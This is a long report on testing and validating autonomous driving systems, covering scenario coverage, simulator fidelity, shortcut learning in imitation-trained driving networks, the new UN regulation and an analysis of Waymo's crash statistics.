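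A cut-in shows how 24 types can turn into an unmanageable number of tests. Suppose the car is closing on the intruding vehicle at v metres per second. It takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a metres per second squared, while the other vehicle holds its speed. To avoid a crash, it needs a gap of at least:

vt + v²/(2a)

UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane-keeping on motorways, uses a formula of this kind with t = 0.35 and a = 6. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car needs a gap of 11.8 metres. If a wet road halves its braking, it needs 20.2 metres. A 15-metre gap is therefore safe on the dry road but too short on the wet one. Doubling the closing speed on the dry road raises the required gap to 40.3 metres. Engineers can't test gap, speed and grip separately, because whether a gap is safe depends on speed and grip.

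A scenario might have six parameters: the car's speed, the closing speed, the gap, how quickly the other vehicle crosses the line, how hard it brakes afterwards, and the curve of the road. Ten values of each give a million concrete scenarios. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of light and five types of vehicle raise the total to 60 million. If each run lasts ten seconds, a single computer working in real time would take 19 years to run them all, and a thousand computers would take a week. Adding a second vehicle with six parameters of its own multiplies the total by a million, so the thousand computers would take about 19,000 years.

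Engineers therefore run a sample and report its coverage, such as the share of each parameter's range or the share of parameter combinations that the tests include. With six parameters of ten values each, about 120 well-chosen runs can include every pair of values at least once. A developer could truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage after running about 0.012% of the million possible scenarios. But a crash that needs a particular closing speed, gap and amount of grip depends on three values together, and 120 runs can include at most 12% of those triples. Neighbouring tests will probably find failures that fill a broad region, but they are more likely to miss failures when a learned driver's behaviour changes abruptly between two tested values.

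Both measures assume that the list of parameters is complete. The library might include every possible value of a road worker's distance, clothing and posture and still leave out whether the pole of the stop sign is loose. A broader measure counts how many situations in new recordings fit none of the library's types. This is the missing-mass problem again, and the result still depends on how narrowly the types are defined.

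ISO 21448 describes the whole task in terms of what the developer knows and whether the car is safe:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a gentle cut-in that the car has passed in tests | Area 2: a cut-in on a wet road that the car is known to fail |
| Unknown | Area 4: an untested situation that the car would handle | Area 3: an untested situation that the car would mishandle |

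The developer aims to shrink the two unsafe areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing a library shows which known situations are unsafe, and the developer can then remove them by repairing the system or tightening its operating limits. Random variation can also reveal some of the unknown hazards in area 3, because it can combine known elements in dangerous ways that nobody had thought of. Hazards with an element missing from the library stay in area 3 until a car meets them on the road or an engineer imagines them.

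Recorded driving can supply new material for scenarios, but someone has to find it. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Waymo study in which 11 rare types of scenario, such as a flock of birds crossing the road, made up 0.03% of the data from 6.4 million miles. Searches commonly use time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. Xiong and colleagues object that such measures cover only pairs of vehicles and miss dangers that involve several. They trained a network to rank recordings by risk. Given one hazardous recording and one ordinary one, it ranked the hazardous one higher about 79% of the time.

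That would help to sort an archive, though it would still miss many hazards. Screening by physical risk also favours near-collisions. When a human driver correctly interprets an unusual sign and passes it calmly, the recording shows nothing that looks risky, even if a driverless car would have misread the sign.

### Waymo's tests on simulated conflicts

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the fullest descriptions of a scenario library in use. Waymo's tests cover conflicts that another road user starts and that require urgent braking or steering. Waymo drew the scenarios from human crash data, its own test driving and expert knowledge of the places where its cars operate. It ran them all in simulation, with sensor data from test tracks, public roads or a simulator.

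The benchmark is a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. This standard is demanding because many real drivers in crashes are distracted, tired or drunk. The software must do at least as well as the model on collisions and the risk of serious injury. Kusano and colleagues say the library converged on a representative set for its operating area as the search for scenarios continued. This is a claim about missing mass, and it is most plausible for common kinds of conflict in cities where Waymo already drives. The programme deliberately leaves out conflicts that the car itself starts, so the hypothetical car that follows its neighbours through a red light could pass every test.

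In an earlier study, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then put Waymo's software in the place of one of the people involved:

| Whom the software replaced | Simulations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The driver who started the conflict | 52 | No crash in any |
| The driver who had to respond | 39 | Avoided the crash in 82%, reduced its severity in 10%, and made no difference in 8%, where another vehicle struck it from behind |

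The perfect score in the top row is weaker evidence of skill than the result in the other row, because drivers start fatal conflicts by doing things such as speeding or running red lights, and software that obeys the rules will avoid those crashes without any special skill. In a follow-up on a subset of the crashes in the other row, the attentive-driver model avoided 62.5% and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The subset is so small that this gap is only a handful of crashes.

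The selection of crashes limits both results. A list of fatal human crashes contains situations that human drivers failed to handle. It leaves out situations that people handle easily but a driverless car might not. The reconstructions can therefore show that the software would have prevented many human crashes, but they can't be used to estimate how many new ones it would cause. To find the net effect, a developer would need an equally good sample of the car's own failures, which comes mainly from road driving.

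### How well simulated results predict real ones

The most direct check is to run the same test in a simulator and on a track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, testing how a car with the open-source Apollo driving system handled encounters with a pedestrian. Over 90% of the tests that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, but only about 60% of those that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe on the track.

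The simulator was thus a useful way to find tests worth running on a track, and its false alarms did little harm. A test that passes in simulation but fails in reality matters more. Showing with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than one test in 1,000 would take about 3,000 track tests without such a mismatch, by the zero-failure formula. Fremont and colleagues ran a few dozen. Even 3,000 tests would validate the simulator only for the kinds of encounter tested on the track.

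Training offers another kind of evidence, because a network can learn from a simulator only to the extent that the simulator resembles the road. In *RoboTron-Sim*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025) simulated 13 types of high-risk event, along with extra scenes at night, in rain and at turns. Adding these to real recordings reduced an established driving model's error in difficult real scenes by only about 1%. The error of a model built around a large language model fell further, from 1.03 to 0.91 metres. Xiao and colleagues then gave this second model the exact position of each camera and a label marking each scene as real or simulated. With these changes, simulated data reduced its error in difficult scenes by 48%.

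These results suggest that differences between simulated and real images can hide most of the value of simulated data, and that developers can recover some of it. But the tests were open-loop, and "difficult" mostly meant darkness, rain and turning. For the rare high-risk events, Xiao and colleagues give examples instead of measured rates.

Some simulated results cannot be checked against real events. In 2020 Waymo published a record of 47 actual and simulated contacts between its cars and other road users or objects, over roughly six million miles in Arizona. Eighteen of these contacts happened on the road. In the other 29 cases, a safety driver took over, and Waymo used simulation to judge that a contact would otherwise have followed. Including the takeovers makes the record more informative, but more than half of it then depends on a model of what other people would have done.

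Simulators are probably more reliable for comparing two versions of the same software than for predicting a crash rate, because many of the simulator's errors affect both versions alike. The comparison fails if an unrealistic feature of the simulator, such as traffic that always gives way, favors one version. A stricter test of prediction, which none of these studies includes, would be for a developer to publish a simulated crash rate before entering a new city and compare it with the actual rate a few years later.

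### The UN regulation

Regulators now have to decide how much of this evidence to accept. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the same rules for automated driving under two international agreements, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the rest. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. Each of their governments can decide whether to adopt the rules, which serve as a template, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

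The 1958 version, draft UN Regulation No. 185, will probably enter into force at the end of January 2027. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), parties have six months from 30 July 2026 to object. The regulation is considered adopted and enters into force at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the parties object. UN News had expected it to enter into force in about a month.

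The regulation sets no required mileage or fixed list of scenarios. The manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using a safety case, which is a structured set of claims with arguments and evidence. According to Inside Global Tech, regulators audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. The rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the forum's session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

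This suits a problem where developers would soon train for any fixed list of tests. It also leaves the hardest judgement, whether the coverage is sufficient, to individual assessors. They can order confirmatory tests, including simulated ones if the simulator is capable of running them. Simulators must meet credibility criteria, and a June 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and limitations. Assessors would then at least know which situations the simulator cannot produce, and could ask what other evidence covers them. The forum's working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

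## Experiments on what driving models learn

A car can pass every test in a scenario library because it has learned the intended rule, or because it relies on a shortcut that gives the same answers. To find out which, researchers need to know what the training data contained and test the network where the shortcut and the rule give different answers. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups used this approach to study networks trained by imitation. They repeatedly found that changes that made a network better at predicting the demonstrator's next action could make it worse at the task.

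### Synthetic mistakes

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a network that Waymo trained on about 60 days of continuous human driving, or almost 30 million examples. A separate perception system gave the network a drawing of the scene from above, with lanes, traffic lights and a box for each road user, so it did not have to interpret camera images. Even so, the network drove poorly when trained by pure imitation, hitting parked cars or getting stuck behind them on narrow streets. The recordings contained no collisions, so the network could learn little from them about avoiding one.

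The team's remedy was to add artificial mistakes to the training data. They took a recorded path, shifted the car's position midway by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to the original destination. Some of the altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles, so the team added penalties for both. They also switched off the imitation part of the loss for a random half of the examples, so that the network learned from those examples only through the penalties and other signals about the scene.

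In closed-loop simulation, the version trained only by imitation recovered from none of 20 displaced starts, while the final version recovered from all of them. In 20 attempts to pass a parked car, the final version collided in 10%, while each of the four simpler versions collided in about half. The final version showed no such advantage behind a slow car, where it twice tried to overtake and grazed the edge of the road. On 10,000 recorded examples, the imitation-only version stayed closer to the human paths than the final version did, so an open-loop test would have ranked the worse driver higher.

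This supports a qualified form of the coverage argument. The network needed examples that careful human driving doesn't contain, and a developer who knew what was missing could supply them.

The network also received the car's positions over the previous eight seconds. Human drivers slow down before a stop sign, so past slowing predicts that the car is about to stop. A network that relied on this shortcut would never start to slow down by itself. Bansal and colleagues withheld the past positions in half of the training examples, which forced the network to find other cues. They did this for every version they tested, so they did not measure how much harm the shortcut would have done.

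The researchers tested what the final version responded to by removing only the stop sign from 20 simulated scenes and only the other vehicles from another 20. The network behaved correctly with and without them in every scene. This is the right kind of test, because a network that had learned to stop at junctions in general would have stopped without the sign too. But each test covered only 20 scenes, so even with no failures, the error rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

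### Causal confusion

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) studied shortcuts of this kind more generally. They imagine a car whose camera sees the dashboard as well as the road. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a network can predict braking from the light without detecting the pedestrian ahead. When the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light to start braking won't brake. Covering the dashboard would make the network drive better, even though it would have less information.

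Testing on more recordings would not expose the fault, because the light and the braking go together in those recordings too. In the notation of causal inference, the network has learned p(A | X), the probability of action A when X is observed. A robust driver needs p(A | do(X)), the probability of A when someone sets X directly. For the dashboard light, p(brake | light on) is close to 1, but p(brake | do(light on)) is no higher than usual, because switching on the light by hand gives a driver no reason to brake.

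De Haan and colleagues used the dashboard only as an illustration and ran their experiments on two simple control problems and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without a display of the player's previous action, which in the games was a small number in the corner of the screen. Networks shown the number needed many more demonstrations to play as well as those trained without it, or never played as well. In Pong, the network shown the number predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored lower when it played.

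De Haan and colleagues cite earlier results by Wang and colleagues from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). But it drove worse, with 2.9 interventions against 1.3 and 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied so much that they are weak evidence on their own, but the network also did worse on the other driving measures.

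De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out by experiment which features the expert used. They trained one network that can act on any subset of the features, ran it with different subsets, and kept the features that went with higher scores. An observation with n features has 2ⁿ possible subsets, which is over a billion for the 30 features they used to describe Pong, so the method estimates each feature's contribution separately instead of trying every subset. On the two control problems, it found the true causes within tens of attempts.

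This method works only if the network can act and somebody can score the result, so recorded driving is not enough. De Haan and colleagues left realistic settings to future work. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) later found a way to identify misleading features by varying only the state in which a task begins. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a feature the expert relied on. They still tested it only on simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

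### Copying the last action

A network is especially likely to rely on the driver's previous action, because people seldom change what they are doing from one moment to the next. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and then drives for 30 seconds, and a network has to predict "brake" or "accelerate" ten times a second. A network that always repeats the driver's last action is right 599 times out of 600, but it would never move a stationary car because it would keep repeating "brake".

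In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) use a similar traffic-light example to explain what they call the copycat problem, in which a network copies its own past actions. They looked for it in six simulated robots, each controlled by a network that saw the current and previous observations. If a network copies itself, its next action should be easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's next action is from the expert's. It was easier in all six tasks, and with a walking humanoid, the prediction error was 38 times smaller for the network than for the expert. One two-legged robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some networks never started moving.

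Hiding the past completely is a poor solution because a single image doesn't show how fast the other cars are going. Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict the previous action from the first network's internal features, and trained the first to make that prediction fail. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove much of what the first network needs to predict the next one, since the two actions are usually the same. They therefore also gave the second network the correct next action, so that the first would learn to discard only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't reveal. Wen and colleagues report significant improvements on simulated robots, but they did not test cars.

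*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) tested driving networks in the CARLA simulator. An automated expert with full knowledge of the simulated world produced 100 hours of demonstrations in one town, and most of the networks trained on 10 of those hours. The test, called NoCrash, also used a second town and two kinds of weather missing from the training data. Cars drove in empty streets, normal traffic and dense traffic, and passed if they reached their destination in time without a collision.

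The networks did well by the standards of the time, including in the new town, but none of the methods tested could handle dense traffic reliably. Some cars also stopped and had great difficulty starting again. In nearly every training example of a stationary car, the car stays still for the next moment, so the networks learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. To reduce it, they made the network also predict the car's speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as free space and traffic lights and to depend less on the speed reading. They kept the reading because a network needs it to judge when to brake or accelerate.

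They also found that extra demonstrations brought diminishing returns and could even worsen performance in unfamiliar conditions. Their explanation is that most new data repeated common behaviour, so the variety of the data grew too slowly. Results also varied considerably between networks trained on the same data, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the examples. So even with a complete description of the training data, a developer would not know how a particular network will drive in a new town.

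Larger models with broader training have not eliminated copying. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of models that write out their reasoning before acting. Some of the smaller ones often returned the car's past path as its future path. The cause may be different this time, because language models also tend to copy text from their prompts.

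### Rare scenes from real roads

Recent benchmarks replace the artificial cues with recordings of unusual traffic. Waymo's long-tail dataset for end-to-end driving, WOD-E2E, contains difficult real scenes, and human raters score possible paths through them. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked whether high scores meant safe driving in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* Their procedure, FluidTest, compares a model's planned path with the one the human driver took to determine whether the difference adds a threat. People label each path, and AI agents then sort the threats into 32 types based on California's driver handbook.

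On 151 WOD-E2E scenes, the results were:

| Model | Average distance from the human path over five seconds | Paths that added a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine, built on a vision-language model | 2.44 m | 65% |
| VMA, the researchers' own model | 2.46 m | 53% |
| RAP, a conventional end-to-end model | 2.62 m | 51% |

The model closest to the human driver added threats most often. A small deviation towards a pedestrian can be worse than a large one away from her. Even among paths that raters scored in the highest band, 40% added a threat.

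These percentages may make the models look worse than they are. Sun and colleagues asked annotators to flag every plausible threat. About half of Poutine's 65% consists of poor driving quality, while 17% of its paths added a collision risk. The human driver gets a perfect score because the human path is the reference. The study doesn't include a second human driver, who might well have taken a path that annotators would flag.

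Sun and colleagues also argue that their labels identify scenes that are hard for every model, because the scenes in which different models added threats overlapped by 73%, while the tenths of scenes with the worst rater scores overlapped by only 25%. But larger sets overlap more by chance. If two models added threats independently in 65% and 51% of scenes, those scenes would overlap by about 40%, whereas two random tenths would overlap by about 5%. Relative to chance, the overlap is greater for the rater scores than for the labels.

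Wagner and colleagues recorded KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 scenes with roadworks, accidents, bad weather and other unusual conditions. They score a planned path from 0 for a crash to 10 for a smooth path like an expert's. A path that is safe but ignores the navigation instruction gets 4 at most. The best model, Alpamayo 2, averaged 5.06.

They also compared the actions each model said it would take with the path it planned. A model might write that it will slow down and steer left around a closed lane, and then plan a path straight ahead at the same speed. Depending on the model, all the stated actions matched the planned path in only 3% to 50% of scenes. This measure is strict, since a scene fails if even one of four steering and acceleration actions doesn't match. Counted individually, 50% to 77% of the actions matched.

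When a model's stated actions and planned path disagreed, the statement was usually better. For eight of the ten models, a simple program that converted the stated actions into a path scored higher than the model's own path. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models reason well but don't follow their reasoning. That conclusion may be too generous, because the gains were largest for the models with the worst paths, and almost any sensible path would have improved on those. For the two best drivers, both versions of Alpamayo, the model's own path scored higher than the converted one. An assessor therefore can't rely on a model's explanation to predict what the car will do.

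### Whether pretraining on language and images helps

The argument for these models, as for Waymo's vision-language model, is that they can use general knowledge. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball rolling into the street. A system with knowledge of children and balls can slow down before any child appears.

The KITScenes results are consistent with such knowledge helping, but they can't show that it does, because the models differ in size and driving data as well as in pretraining. Three of the four driving models that write out their reasoning scored higher than all three models that don't. The fourth, AutoVLA, scored 3.13, below the conventional models UniAD (3.29) and DMAD (3.52).

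The models' written reasoning contributed very little. When Wagner and colleagues removed it, three of the four driving models scored slightly higher and the fourth slightly lower, and no score changed by more than 0.16 points. When they made the two Alpamayo models write nonsense instead of reasoning, the planned paths remained mostly sensible. If general knowledge improves the paths these models plan, it must do so through something other than the written reasoning.

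Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, ran a better-controlled experiment. Their dataset has 20,000 clips of rare situations from four American cities, with labels that describe where things are, explain what the driver did, and assess what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. They trained versions of one model on the same clips with different labels. The version trained only on the driver's path scored 64.98 out of 100 for planning, and adding all three kinds of label raised the score to 73.09. Neither version generated text during the test, so training on the labels had improved the planned path itself.

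Making a model write out its reasoning while driving brought no further gain. A version that did this scored 70.23, compared with 70.91 for a similar version that didn't. It also took 1.7 seconds per decision instead of 0.2, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels another 21 metres in the extra time.

The two versions in the main comparison started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment measures the value of the labels but not of pretraining. The test clips came from the same cities and showed the same kinds of situation as the training clips. The result therefore shows that explanations help a model learn rare situations of kinds it has trained on, but not that they help it handle new kinds.

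General vision-language models did much better at describing these scenes than at measuring them. Without training on driving clips, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73% of multiple-choice questions about motion correctly but located objects correctly less than 3% of the time. Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, located 0.1% of objects correctly before training on the clips and 46% afterward. Even after training, none of its predictions of how objects would move over the next five seconds was accurate to within a metre on average.

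How Alpamayo 1.5 compares with UniAD depends on the test. Alpamayo comfortably beat UniAD on KITScenes, which neither model had trained on. On nuReasoning, which only UniAD had trained on, UniAD won 55.65 to 50.45. Alpamayo was slightly better at avoiding collisions there. It lost mainly because half of the score for a safe path depends on similarity to the human driver. A model that drives safely in an unfamiliar place, but differently from the human, would lose points.

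Huang and colleagues also trained their own model on one dataset and tested it on another. A version trained on NAVSIM, a collection of more ordinary driving, scored 52.63 on nuReasoning, about 12 points less than the version trained on nuReasoning's paths alone. The version trained on nuReasoning with every label scored 72.73 on NAVSIM, against 81.95 for the version trained on NAVSIM. Different cameras and scoring rules may explain some of the loss, but using a pretrained vision-language model did not make up for the lack of training on the target dataset.

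FluidTest, KITScenes and nuReasoning are open-loop, so they don't test whether a model recovers from its own errors. Wagner and colleagues checked their score against closed-loop simulation and found a correlation of 0.59, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. To settle the question of pretraining, a researcher would have to train the same network on the same driving data with and without it, then have both versions drive in a town that was not in either's training data.

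### Telling incompetence from a proxy goal

An experiment can show whether a car that errs in a new situation has lost its skill or is pursuing a proxy goal. Suppose researchers want to know whether a car sets off because its own light is green or because its neighbours move. They can vary the two independently:

| | Neighbours stay still | Neighbours set off |
|---|---|---|
| **Own light red** | Both rules: wait | Intended rule: wait. Proxy: go |
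| **Own light green, way clear** | Intended rule: go. Proxy: wait | Both rules: go |

Only two of the four combinations distinguish the rules, and both are rare in ordinary traffic. A car with the proxy goal goes in the right-hand column and waits in the left-hand one, whatever its own light shows. A car that fails to detect its light might also go on red, but whether it went would not depend on the neighbours.

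The researchers then have to check how well the car drives when it makes the wrong choice. If it still drives skilfully, that suggests it has learned a proxy goal, whereas clumsy driving suggests that the unfamiliar scene has disrupted its skills in general. Testing the car in equally unusual scenes where the two rules agree would help to separate these explanations.

A study therefore demonstrates a proxy goal if it separates the cue from the intended reason, the behaviour follows the cue, and the skill survives:

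| Study | Cue separated from reason? | Behaviour followed the cue? | Skill intact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, removing signs and vehicles | Yes | No | Yes |
| de Haan and colleagues, games and control problems | Yes | Yes | Not shown, because they measured only the score |
| Wen and colleagues, simulated robots | Yes | Yes | No, some fell or never moved |
| Codevilla and colleagues, stopped cars | Yes, when the car should restart | Yes | Unclear |
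| Wagner and colleagues, KITScenes | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues, nuReasoning | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sun and colleagues, FluidTest | No | Not tested | Not tested |

None of the seven passes. The inertia problem comes closest, because the same car may drive well until it stops. But staying still takes no skill, so a stationary car gives no evidence of competent pursuit. Researchers could test this by giving the network a false speed reading at a green light. If the car then pulled away and drove normally, its skills would be intact and the true speed reading would have been holding it back.

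A low score is also ambiguous. Because it measures only success at the intended task, it could mean that the network has become less competent or that it is competently doing something else. The Grand Theft Auto results that de Haan and colleagues cite are slightly more informative, since extra collisions suggest a loss of competence.

The absence of a clear case is weak evidence that driving networks don't learn proxy goals, because the three recent benchmarks never separate a cue from the reason for an action. In the older experiments where behaviour followed a cue, the cue was the network's own last action or current speed, and following it makes the car repeat that action or stand still. A car that follows the movement of neighbouring cars, however, can still drive well. Bansal and colleagues show that researchers can easily separate cues from reasons in simulation. Their network passed,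 but they tested only stop signs and other vehicles, in familiar kinds of scenes.

A direct experiment would use training data in which the car's own traffic light and the movement of neighbouring cars almost always agree, then test all four combinations of the two. Researchers could raise the share of disagreeing examples in steps, from none to perhaps one in a hundred, and record the share at which the network switches to the intended rule. They would need to train several networks at each step, since Codevilla and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data can behave quite differently. The results would show how many counterexamples it takes before a network stops relying on a proxy, and whether adding ordinary driving data changes that number.

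## What the crash record of driverless fleets shows

Experiments can isolate the rule a network follows, but only in scenes that a researcher has set up. A fleet's crash record reflects how the whole system performed in everything the cars met. Waymo publishes the largest public record of this kind on its Safety Impact hub. The latest release, announced on 24 September 2026, covers 271.3 million rider-only miles in five areas up to the end of June. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 55 more crashes causing serious injury or death over the same distance in the same places, so its cars had 95% fewer. The same fleet has passed stopped school buses and driven into roadworks. The record is therefore the best evidence that a system can have a low average risk while its training coverage is still incomplete.

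### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

The comparison needs crash counts and mileage for both the fleet and human drivers. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It takes human crashes from police records in the counties where it operates, and human mileage from state data. It excludes freeways from both sets of figures because its cars have driven few miles on them. A crash counts as serious, regardless of who caused it, if police reported that anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo, was killed or suffered an incapacitating injury.

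Waymo then makes three adjustments, the first of which is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Using 1.9 would make an average driver look almost 80% worse than average.

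It also weights the human rate by location, because crash rates are higher in dense districts. If Waymo drives a tenth of its miles in one part of a city, that part makes up a tenth of the benchmark. The resulting human benchmarks are 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

The last adjustment accounts for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Dividing the reported rate by 0.68 raises it by 47%. Without this adjustment, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for serious injuries or airbags, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage slightly.

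### Three serious crashes instead of 58

The 95% reduction is based on very few crashes. If 55 fewer crashes is a 94.8% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 (55/0.948) and Waymo had three. The figures for individual cities imply that one was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

To see how far chance could have affected that count, suppose that a fleet with Waymo's true level of safety would average μ serious crashes over this distance. If crashes happen independently, the probability of exactly k crashes follows the Poisson distribution:

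P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

The 95% interval runs from the μ at which three or more crashes would have only a 2.5% chance to the μ at which three or fewer would. These values are 0.62 and 8.77. Dividing them by 58 gives between 1% and 15% of the human rate, or a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Waymo's own method also allows for chance in the human crash counts, but that adds very little, because human drivers covered billions of miles. The same calculation gives narrower intervals for the more common outcomes:

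| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Results for single cities need more care. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but the three figures differ greatly in strength:

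| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected | Observed | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | Negligible |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.08% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.005% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a one-in-seven chance of a clean record in Atlanta. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said in a June Waymo release that consistency across locations helps support the conclusions. Her point holds for the injury and airbag figures, because even Atlanta has enough of those crashes for a statistically significant result.

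The intervals account only for chance. If Waymo cannot get a police report in time for publication, it marks the crash as "unknown" and leaves it out of the serious category. If five such crashes proved serious, the reduction would fall to 86%. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes at 170 million miles and 94% fewer at 220 million, which suggests that all three serious crashes had happened by the end of 2025. Missing police reports may partly explain why none appear in early 2026.

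A few more crashes could also change the count quickly. In July 2026 a car hit a pedestrian in Los Angeles, crossed the centre line and struck a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian's injury was serious, so the crash would count. The Machine Record also reproduces Waymo's reports of two later crashes with alleged serious injuries, in Los Angeles in September and Atlanta in October. Waymo says that in both, a speeding vehicle crossed into the Waymo's path. If police classify all three crashes as serious, the count will double, although the fleet has also driven tens of millions more miles.

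### Earlier studies

Waymo's researchers first compared crash rates at 7.1 million miles. Their later peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, divided crashes into 11 types. In its summary of that study, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

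Insurance claims are a separate source of data. A peer-reviewed study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. A larger study, at 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police, and they come closer to measuring fault because they concern harm for which somebody holds the driver liable. The larger study also compared Waymo with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years and still found reductions of 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain very little of the difference.

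### Who causes the remaining crashes

Waymo's advantage varies greatly by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes at intersections over the 271 million miles, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. These now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 that were serious enough to cause an injury or open an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12, somebody ran into a moving one. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and in the other four, fault was mixed or unclear. The review relied on Waymo's descriptions of the crashes, which the other drivers might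 dispute.

One of the four unclear cases happened near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road. The car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6. Waymo estimated that a human driver would have hit the child at 14, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). Understanding AI raises the question of whether the car should have been going more slowly while parents were dropping off children, which a comparison of braking can't answer.

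Most of the other possible mistakes involved too much caution. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked, ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. In San Francisco in 2023, a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, moved when it should have stayed still. Another vehicle had thrown a woman into its path, and after stopping, the Cruise car pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. Neither "stay still after a collision" nor "move out of the way" is correct in both situations, and very few crashes would provide examples from which a network could learn the difference.

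These patterns help explain how a system with gaps in its coverage can beat human drivers. Waymo lists speeding, impairment, distraction and unbelted passengers among the main causes of fatal crashes, and alcohol and phones don't affect its software. Suppose, for illustration, that such lapses cause 90% of human crashes and unusual situations cause the other 10%. A car that never had these lapses but crashed three times as often as people in unusual situations would still crash 70% less often overall.

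### Why deaths remain unsettled

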